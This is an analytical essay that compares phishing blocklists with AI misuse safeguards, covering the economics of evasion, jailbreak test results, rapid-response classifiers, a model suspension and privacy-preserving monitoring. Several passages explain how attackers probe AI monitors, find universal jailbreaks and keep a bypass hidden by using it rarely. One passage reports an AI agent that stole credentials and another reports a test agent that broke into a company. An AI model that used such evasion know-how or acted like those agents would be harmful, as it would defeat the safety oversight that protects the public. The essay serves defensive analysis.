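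Phishing was also short-lived long before AI could build the pages. Most campaigns in the 2009 test of browser toolbars ended within two hours. Later studies measured lifetimes differently, so their figures can't show a trend. By 2026, researchers had measured how well AI builds phishing pages, but these data do not establish that AI has shortened the life of phishing sites or made blocklists less effective.

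AI could still weaken defences that rely on recognising copied kit code, because a model can write new code for each page. Defenders may be able to look instead for traits that AI-built pages share. Ji and colleagues found that the models usually reproduced a company's name but seldom its logo, and often left out the font settings of login forms. Attackers could correct these details once detectors began to rely on them.

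### When an evasion pays

Finding a new way around a defence takes time and money. Let *v* be the value of an evasion to the attacker per day, *L* the number of days until the defender counters it, and *C* the cost of finding it. The evasion pays if

*v* × *L* > *C*

Suppose an evasion costs $6,000 to find and works for 30 days. A small attacker who gains $300 a day from it earns $9,000, for a profit of $3,000. The table compares this attacker with a larger one who gains $2,000 a day.

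| | Days the evasion works | Small attacker's profit | Large attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 30 | $3,000 | $54,000 |
| The defender halves *L* | 15 | −$1,500 | $24,000 |
| The defender doubles *C* | 30 | −$3,000 | $48,000 |

Either halving *L* or doubling *C* is enough to deter the small attacker. The large attacker continues in both cases, but halving *L* also halves the time in which the evasion does harm, while doubling *C* leaves it working for the full 30 days. Shortening *L* is therefore the better defence against evasions that would be profitable either way, as long as the harm builds up over time.

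If an attacker needs only one answer from an AI model, they get the full value on the first day, so the defender has to raise *C* or prevent the answer in some other way.

Phishing kits spread the cost of finding an evasion across many customers. An evasion that brings one phisher $20 a day for 30 days is worth $600, less than the $6,000 it costs to find. With 50 customers it is worth $30,000, so a kit seller may find it worth developing. The defender would have to counter it within six days to make it unprofitable. But an evasion that 50 people use also gives the defender many more chances to notice it.

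Many of the defences in earlier sections act on one of these quantities. Real-time blocklists and systems that link addresses into campaigns shorten *L*. Crawlers that imitate people and monitors with several independent checks raise *C*. Cancelling stolen cards reduces *v*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a strategy that combines all three. The company says it aims to make any bypass of its safeguards either narrow, which limits *v*, or very expensive to find, and to detect successful attacks quickly.

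### Testing a defence before using it

A phisher can test a page against Google's blocklist for free by opening the page in Chrome. If a warning appears, the phisher moves the page and tries again. Testing carries no penalty, and the privacy of the lookup protects attackers as well as users, because Google can't tell a phisher's check from a victim's.

Testing an AI monitor is riskier. The developer's servers log every attempt, successful or not, along with the account that made it, and repeated failures can get that account banned. A search that takes hundreds of attempts therefore adds the cost of replacement accounts to *C*. It may also reveal the evasion to the developer before the attacker has finished it, which shortens *L*.

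These advantages depend on what the developer does with its records. In August 2026, the Cognitive Revolution podcast interviewed Adam Gleave of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The interview notes, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, describe a test in which FAR.AI tried about 1,500 attacks, mostly combinations of publicly known methods, on four leading models. The testers counted an attack as universal if it got detailed answers to at least 75 percent of the questions in one area of harm.

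Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all the attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave way to hundreds of universal ones, at a cost of less than $300 in usage fees for each one found. An evasion that costs $300 and brings in $50 a day pays for itself in six days, so a developer with safeguards like these would have to react very quickly. (The $300 leaves out the testers' time.)

An attacker can also practise on an open-weight model, which leaves no record with any developer. According to Gleave, attacks prepared this way transfer less well to the leading models than they once did, because developers' training methods have diverged.

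### Updating the monitor and searching the logs

When an AI developer improves its monitor, the new version can protect all the traffic on its own servers at once. The developer can also run it on stored conversations to find people who evaded the old one. A blocklist operator can rarely do this, because old phishing pages are usually offline and its crawler may have saved only the harmless version.

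A developer can look back only for as long as it keeps records. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days, so if it discovered an evasion 45 days after the first use, the records from the first 15 days would be gone.

Searching the logs for one known technique also raises false alarms, but it should raise fewer than a monitor that has to recognise every kind of misuse, because the search can use a much narrower test. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would wrongly flag 300,000 of 300 million harmless conversations.

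### Learning from a few attacks

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers should stop looking for a perfect defence and get better at reacting to new attacks. They tested this on six published types of attack and three language models, each with a classifier that checked incoming requests. Their best method worked as follows:

1. The developer observes one successful attack of each type.
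2. A language model writes about 1,000 similar attacks for each type, with different harmful aims.
3. The developer retrains the classifier on these attacks and on harmless requests. It then sets the threshold so that the system refuses about as many harmless requests as before.

This reduced the success of new attacks of the same types by 99.6 percent, and of altered versions that the classifier had not been trained on by 93.6 percent. An altered attack that had worked half the time would now work about 3 percent of the time, so an attacker would need about 31 attempts on average instead of two. Those extra attempts also make the attacker easier to find if the AI service keeps records.

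Without the artificial examples, the attacks' average success rate after retraining was 12 percent, compared with about 1.3 percent with the full set. A simpler defence that searched requests for text patterns also did well against attacks like those it had observed, but it weakened more when the attacks changed. Blocklists have the same weakness, and Chiba and colleagues remedy it in a similar way, by generating campaign rules from a single address.

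The experiment assumes that the developer can recognise a successful attack after the model has answered. This may be the hardest step in practice, and an attack that nobody notices never enters the training data. The researchers also fixed the altered attacks in advance, so the results cover only one round of adaptation. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the method works might design attacks to evade it, and that the method may be inadequate if a single answer can cause serious harm.

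The 2026 case of Claude Fable 5 tested rapid response in practice. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within about two and a half weeks to counter the Amazon researchers' bypass. This classifier raised more false alarms, unlike the retrained one in the 2024 experiment, which barely increased refusals of harmless requests. The high success rate of Anthropic's classifier also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report.

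Developers can't respond to every bypass with the same urgency. Anthropic and several partners have drafted a scale for bypasses that involve cybersecurity, with five levels from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for four qualities:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could discover it

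The first two are close to *v*, and the last two relate to an attacker's costs. A bypass scores zero overall if it adds nothing to what is already available. Anthropic gives the example of a bypass that makes a model find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The bypass would have been serious just before then, but today it would score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw. The scale is a draft. Its scores would be more convincing if somebody other than the developer assigned them, because a developer has an interest in finding that a bypass of its own model is minor.

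### Withholding the model

An AI developer can also withdraw a model or choose not to release it, options that blocklist operators lack because they don't control the web.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed Amazon's report of the bypass, although Anthropic says the government's letter did not explain its concerns in detail.

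On 26 June, the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and four days later lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

The withdrawal immediately stopped all use of the bypass on Fable 5, while the repair took more than two weeks. *L* in the payoff condition therefore no longer depended on how quickly Anthropic could train a classifier. But every honest user also lost the model, which is a large sacrifice for closing a minor gap.

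Anthropic argued that the gap was minor, because less capable models could find the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the one working demonstration of an attack. It warned that withdrawing models over such narrow findings would halt nearly all new releases by the leading developers.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic had judged the version without strict safeguards too dangerous for the public. If people can easily get around the safeguards, the public version could pose a similar risk. The disagreement is therefore about how much the bypass unlocked. Anthropic's tests suggest this bypass gave attackers almost nothing new, but the Center's argument would be strong if a bypass worked for many dangerous tasks.

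Five months later, Anthropic voluntarily held back models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him explaining that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models.

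The payoff condition helps explain why classifiers that were good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. A more capable model is more useful to attackers, so *v* rises. If *C* and *L* stay the same, evasions that were not worth finding before become worthwhile.

Holding a model back also makes defence harder, because rapid response depends on observing real attacks, which can't happen until attackers can use the model. Limited releases, such as the one for Mythos 5, let a developer learn from a smaller group of users first, though vetted partners may behave quite differently from attackers. Developers can withdraw a model only if they host it, so they can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

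### Whether defence is gaining

Gleave worked on attacks against AI systems for a decade and for most of that time thought the problem of stopping them was unsolvable. He now believes defenders have the advantage when an attacker wants a model's detailed help over many messages. Changes too small to notice can fool an image classifier, but a language model has to understand a harmful request and keep cooperating through a long exchange, and a monitor can catch the attempt at any point.

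The FAR.AI test supports him for the two strongest models. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because the testers did not adjust their attacks after refusals, as a real attacker would. Cognitive Revolution reports that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards. Several weeks of expert work might cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is too much for most people who want help with scam messages, but not for a government or a well-funded criminal group.

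Progress also varies between developers. Gleave says that one company may treat a serious bypass as an emergency, while another replies that fixing it isn't on its roadmap, in which case *L* has no limit. Gemini and Grok resisted attacks much better on biology than on chemical, nuclear and explosives topics, which suggests that their developers know how to build stronger safeguards but have not yet applied them to every topic.

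He is less hopeful about work that serves both attack and defence. When one of OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, investigators had to use an open-weight model for part of their analysis because the closed models refused to help. A safeguard that makes attacks harder can also hinder the people responding to them.

Defenders can stop most large-scale misuse without closing every gap. An attacker who wants to run thousands of scams has to use a bypass often, which risks discovery, or give up most of the profit. The opposing view is that one lasting gap is enough. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal bypass for its models, and a patient attacker could keep it secret for a very long time by using it rarely, which would leave few traces.

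An attacker who wants help with a weapon that could kill many people may need a gap in the defences to work only a few times. Fewer people can find a gap when it takes more effort, but once someone has found one, even a rapid response may come too late. The case that defenders are gaining is therefore much stronger for fraud and routine cybercrime than for the rare misuse that developers fear most.

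## Reporting, sharing and privacy

Someone other than the defender often learns of an attack first. How much that person's report helps depends on where they send it, what it contains and whether the recipient passes it on.

### Where a phishing report goes

In most of the PhishTime experiments, Oest and colleagues reported each artificial phishing site to several organisations at once. They reported another 432 sites to only one organisation, either the APWG or PayPal, then watched the blocklists for seven days.

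| Reported only to | Safe Browsing, desktop | Safe Browsing, mobile Chrome and Safari | SmartScreen | Opera, desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APWG | 98.1% | 51.9% | 100.0% | 41.7% |
| PayPal | 16.2% | 13.0% | 38.4% | 6.5% |

A single report to the APWG was enough to get nearly every site onto the two largest desktop lists, because the APWG shares the addresses it receives with other organisations.

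The comparison is somewhat unfair to PayPal. The researchers alternated between the two organisations, and one of PayPal's turns came in September 2019, when its detection system failed. That month, 81 of the 108 sites reported only to PayPal never received a crawler visit. But even in May, Safe Browsing had flagged less than half of the PayPal group, so the failure does not explain the whole gap. When a report to PayPal did get a site onto Safe Browsing's list, it took about an hour and a half less than a report to the APWG.

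Oest and colleagues recommend reporting to several organisations. They warn that one organisation can become a choke point if everyone depends on it for a certain type of threat. A central office for all reports would have the same weakness and could also raise legal and privacy problems. They suggest that one or more trusted intermediaries route reports instead.

Even reporting a phishing site to everyone sometimes fails. In October 2019, SmartScreen flagged one baseline site and many other crawlers visited it, but Google's crawler never did. Google probably had not acted on the researchers' report, and it apparently did not hear about the site from anyone else.

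### What a phishing report contains

A report that contains only an address may achieve little if the site is cloaked. In July 2019, Google released a Chrome extension, Suspicious Site Reporter, that lets people send evidence as well. Its reports include a screenshot, the page's code, the chain of redirects and details of the connection and browser used to reach the page.

Oest and colleagues tested the extension that December on 108 sites that opened only for visitors with US IP addresses. They reported half of the sites through the extension and half through Google's ordinary form, which accepted only a URL.

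| | Address only | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that Safe Browsing flagged | 20.4% | 90.7% |
| Time until it flagged the first site | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Median time to a flag, among flagged sites | 38 minutes | 10 hours 13 minutes |
| Average crawler requests per site | 5 | 16 |
| Requests that reached the phishing page | 2 | 14 |

The long median time to flagging makes reports with evidence look slower than they were. When reports gave only an address, Google flagged 11 of the 54 sites, all within about four hours. When reports included evidence, its crawlers kept returning and it flagged 49. Both groups had the same number of flagged sites after five hours, so Google would probably have missed most of the sites it flagged later if the reports had not included evidence.

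The ordinary form still protected users slightly better during those first five hours. A screenshot that leads to a warning after ten hours is useless against an attack that gets all its victims in three. An operator could avoid this trade-off by quickly checking every report first, then using the evidence for a second check.

Evidence submitted with a report seems to help blocklists recognize a phishing page as well as get past cloaking. When reports gave only the address, Google's crawlers retrieved the phishing page from half of the sites but flagged only a fifth. The researchers ran this comparison only once and with one type of cloaking, so the size of the benefit could differ elsewhere.

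SmartScreen and Opera flagged none of the 108 sites, even though Google listed 60 of them. The researchers had reported these sites only to Google, and its verdicts evidently did not reach the other two lists within the week.

### Companies that kept their lists to themselves

Many banks hire take-down companies, which find phishing sites and ask hosting companies or registrars to remove them. *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) analysed six months of phishing addresses from several sources, including two take-down companies. Each company knew about many sites that the other had missed, but the companies did not share their lists.

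Suppose company A has a contract to protect a bank, and company B finds a fake page that imitates the bank. B has no contract with the bank, so it does nothing, and A does nothing because it doesn't know about the page.

Clayton's slides, *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"* (2008), show that phishing sites on free web hosting stayed online for an average of 4.3 hours if the imitated company knew about them and 114.7 hours if it did not. For sites on hacked machines, the averages were 3.5 and 103.8 hours.

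*Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, reports that phishing sites lasted about five days longer when the responsible take-down company never learned of them, and about two days longer when it learned late. Moore and Clayton estimated that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk. This figure is rough and measures exposure rather than money stolen. It may also overstate what sharing could achieve, since the sites a company fails to find may be harder to remove for other reasons.

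Sharing would have helped A's clients more than B's. It would have cut the six-month exposure of A's banks by 59 percent, from $276 million to $113 million, and that of B's banks by 11 percent, from $32 million to $28.5 million. B therefore had little reason to give its list away, even though the banks as a group would have gained a great deal.

Eric Olson of Cyveillance, another take-down company, objected that finding phishing sites takes expensive technology and staff. He argued that the best companies would stop investing or leave the business if they had to give their results to weaker competitors. Moore and Clayton agreed that free-riding was a concern but doubted it would drive the best companies out. They pointed out that antivirus companies had been sharing samples of malicious software since the early 1990s.

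Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* proposed a way to pay for sharing. Every company would send its full list to a trusted third party, such as the APWG, which would immediately pass the combined list to all members. An auditor would later count the sites each company had found for the others. If A had found 200 sites targeting B's clients that B had missed, and B had found 100 targeting A's clients that A had missed, B would pay A a fee for the difference of 100.

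The fee gives companies a reason to cheat, because they could copy addresses from the shared list and claim to have found them. Moore and Clayton suggested planting a few fake addresses to catch this. A reader pointed out that a dishonest company could also create phishing sites and charge for finding them. Another reader, from PhishLabs, wrote that many take-down companies had contracts that forbade sharing, because internet providers had given them the underlying spam data on that condition.

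### How far apart the lists are

Blocklists still differed many years later. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* compared the APWG's list with six others and measured how long each took to list a domain after the APWG did. The median delay was between 2.3 and 4.4 days for PhishStats, Malware-filter, OpenPhish and PhishTank, 64.4 days for Phishing.Database, and 930.8 days for Phishunt.

These figures probably exaggerate the delays. The researchers had collected the APWG's list since July 2021 but the others only since May 2024. If the APWG and another list had both added a domain in 2021, the other list could appear almost three years late. That may explain much of Phishunt's result. The figure for Phishing.Database is also weak because the researchers had only 236 domains from it.

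No list in the collection was complete. The collection contains 765,910 different domains, of which 697,237 were on the APWG's list, so the other six lists had at least 68,673 domains that the APWG's list lacked. Phishing domains stayed registered for an average of 11.5 days after detection, so people remained exposed if their protection depended on a list that lacked them.

### What AI companies can share

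Phishing addresses are easy to share because an address leads to the same site in every browser. Google could send the address of the fake bank page to Microsoft, and Microsoft could open the page, check it and add the address to SmartScreen. The address also reveals little about the victims.

A harmful request to an AI model is much harder to use in this way, because a user can reword it endlessly. A shared list of exact requests would match almost nothing. Known images of child sexual abuse are an exception, since companies can compare their hashes. For most other misuse, AI companies have to share something more general:

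| What a company shares | How another company can use it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern, such as a new way around safeguards | Generate similar examples and retrain its monitor | The description could help attackers if it leaked |
| Account details, such as payment or network information | Look for the same person among its own users | They concern identifiable people, some of them innocent |
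| Methods for building and testing monitors | Improve its own safeguards | They may reveal commercial secrets |

Account details are also hard to verify. Moore and Clayton wanted take-down companies to share unverified web addresses because each recipient could open the page and judge for itself. An AI company can't check another company's banned accounts this way, because the conversations are on the other company's servers. The company that banned the accounts would have to disclose private conversations or ask the recipient to trust its judgment.

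Suppose a developer sends four competitors a list of 1,000 banned accounts, and 90 percent of the bans are correct. If the competitors copy every ban, 100 honest people lose access to five services instead of one. It would be safer for each competitor to treat a match as a reason to check its own records more closely. That would still help catch the other 900 if they misused the competitors' services too.

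The Frontier Model Forum is the main venue for AI companies to exchange warnings. It announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. The announcement gives no figures for how many warnings the members exchange or how quickly, so outsiders can't measure delays between companies as they can between blocklists.

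Developers also publish some of what they find. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, for example, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. Public reports also reach developers outside the Forum, but they may come out months after the attack, and attackers can read them.

Competition law limits these exchanges by restricting agreements between rivals, so a technical warning about a new attack is easier to defend than an agreement to refuse the same customers. Privacy law restricts what companies may share about identifiable users. If a developer has promised business customers not to share their data, those contracts can also limit what it passes on, as contracts did for take-down companies.

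### Reporting a broken safeguard

People outside the AI companies also find weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks, although companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They contrast this with cybersecurity, which built a disclosure system decades ago. A researcher who finds a software flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maker and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing.

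Reporting a phishing page is simpler than reporting a jailbreak, because the reporter only has to receive the link. To demonstrate a jailbreak, a researcher has to make the model produce something forbidden. The monitor can't easily distinguish this from an attack, so the researcher could lose their account. If the same method works on several companies' models, the researcher may have to contact each company separately.

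The PhishTime experiment suggests that reports should contain evidence, but evidence of a jailbreak is more dangerous than evidence of phishing. An attacker learns very little from a screenshot of a fake bank page, whereas a full record of a successful jailbreak may contain both the method and the harmful answer. A reporting channel for jailbreaks therefore needs to handle reports securely and protect honest researchers.

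Some developers do invite outsiders to test their systems, as Anthropic did for its classifiers. A bounty programme partly addresses the criticism, but only for the models and topics the developer includes.

### Moving to the least protected service

When one service becomes harder to abuse, some attackers move to another. This is called displacement, and it limits what any single company can achieve.

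The evidence from phishing is mixed. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* links the end of Freenom's free domains in early 2023 with a rise in phishing under .cn, China's country code. But its count of .cn domains bought for abuse was already 9,234 in 2022. The count fell to 2,045 in 2023 and rose to 7,060 in the first ten months of 2024, so .cn did not simply take over from Freenom.

Attackers registered 118,647 domains under the study's ten most common domain endings in 2022 and 85,144 in 2023. The total for the eight of these endings that Freenom did not run also fell. Either some attackers gave up, or they moved to places these figures don't cover, such as rarer endings and free website services.

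Switching AI services can be as simple as opening another account. Suppose a fraudster could gain $5,000 by using a strong model but would have to spend $10,000 to get around its safeguards. A weaker model would bring in $2,000, and its safeguards would cost $100 to defeat. The fraudster chooses the weaker model and makes $1,900. Doubling the cost of defeating the strong model's safeguards would not change that choice, but raising the cost for the weaker model above $2,000 would make the fraud unprofitable.

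The strong model's safeguards were still useful in this example because they left the fraudster with a less capable tool. Misuse that moves to another tool can do less harm, especially if that tool is much worse at the task.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports that the cost of defeating safeguards varies more than a hundredfold across four leading developers. With differences this large, helping the developer with the weakest safeguards catch up could prevent more misuse than further improving the strongest safeguards. The developer with the strongest safeguards may have little commercial reason to help, much as company B had little reason to share its list with company A.

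Downloadable models limit what such help can achieve. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* points out that nobody can patch copies of an open-weight model that are already in use. A company that rents out access to the model could run a monitor and receive warnings from other companies, but those warnings don't prevent misuse of private copies.

### What a monitor may see

A developer may not be free to keep everything it receives, even on its own servers. Banks, hospitals and law firms send AI models confidential material, and many want zero data retention, which means that automated systems check each request and answer before the developer discards both. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* sums up customers' concerns as where the provider stores their data, how long it keeps the data and what it does with it.

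A monitor is much worse at detecting split tasks and stolen keys without records. Anthropic therefore applied Claude Fable 5's 30-day retention rule even to organisations that previously had zero retention.

Many customers in regulated industries found the rule hard to accept. If an extra company stores their data, they may have to notify their own clients, change contracts and carry out new audits. Some must also follow rules on who may read material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

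Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced on 1 September 2026 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. The public beta began in November, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes how the beta works. For a bank that stores its data in its own cloud account, the process is roughly this:

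1. An employee or an AI agent at the bank sends Claude a request. Automated safeguards check it individually, as they already did under zero retention.
2. The request and the answer go into the bank's cloud storage, encrypted with the bank's own keys. The bank decides who has access and keeps a log of it. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company retains a copy after the transfer.
3. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic across many sessions and accounts. They look for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, for signs of stolen keys and for agents that go beyond what their users intended.
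4. If the systems find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no requests or answers. The bank's security team can collect it from storage or have it sent to the software it uses for other security alerts.
5. The bank's staff look up the relevant conversations and decide what to do. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can read them.

Anthropic runs the detection on its own platform. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs it and the data stay within that company's systems. Anthropic does not charge for the service, but customers pay for the storage.

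OpenAI is testing a different arrangement, called Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system also looks for patterns across related interactions. The customer can keep the data or let OpenAI store it encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives a narrowly defined safety signal but not the requests or answers behind it.

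### How this differs from private address checking

Chrome's real-time check, which uses a relay to separate addresses from the people visiting them, also limits what a central operator learns. The three designs protect privacy in different ways:

| | Chrome's real-time check | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the automated check uses | Shortened hashes of a web address | Full conversations over a period | Related interactions over a period |
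| What protects privacy | The operator doesn't learn who is asking | The customer controls the data and who may read them | The customer controls the data or the keys |
| Who receives the warning | The person about to open the page | The customer's security team | OpenAI |

Chrome can send Google so little because Google has already judged the page, whereas misuse-monitoring software has to read the conversation. Anthropic's design keeps its employees from seeing the text, but its software still has access, and customers have to trust that the software does only what Anthropic promises.

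The relay would also defeat the purpose of a misuse monitor. It keeps Google from connecting one person's lookups, but a monitor has to connect a user's requests to find a campaign. AI developers can limit who sees those connections, but they can't remove them without losing this kind of detection.

### When the customer is the only reviewer

In some cases the customer is the best reviewer. If the customer is a bank and a Safety Case concerns someone testing a network, the bank can check whether it hired that person, while Anthropic would have to ask. The bank also has good reason to act if someone has stolen its key.

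The arrangement works less well if the customer is the abuser or profits from the abuse. A company that knowingly resells access to criminals could ignore its alerts. Anthropic offers the system only to eligible organisations, which should keep out many such companies. But an honest organisation can still have a dishonest department or a careless security team.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that regulated companies now have to staff the alert queue themselves. Large banks already have teams for this, but a smaller company may leave alerts unread for days, however quickly the software raises them.

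Separate reviewers may also miss connections between customers. Suppose an attacker steals keys from 20 companies and uses each for a small part of one campaign. If each company has an independent 10 percent chance of noticing its part, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A developer that saw one such case could search for the same attacker elsewhere and perhaps cancel all 20 keys. Companies acting alone would cancel only two keys on average. Anthropic describes scanning across a customer's sessions and accounts, but not across the stored data of different customers.

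Anthropic also loses material for improving its monitors. It does not train its classifiers on the stored conversations, so a new attack on one customer does not automatically improve protection for the others. This matters for rapid response, which needs at least one example of each new attack.

OpenAI's signal could avoid some of these problems, because the company can see when several customers get similar alerts or when one customer never acts on them. But without seeing the conversations, OpenAI can't easily tell a real attack from a false alarm, and may still have to ask the customer.

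Customers of either company could voluntarily report the attacks they confirm, with confidential details removed. Like the reports with screenshots in PhishTime, these would give a defender evidence from someone who had seen content the defender had not. The take-down companies' experience suggests that customers may need an incentive, such as receiving warnings from other customers in return.
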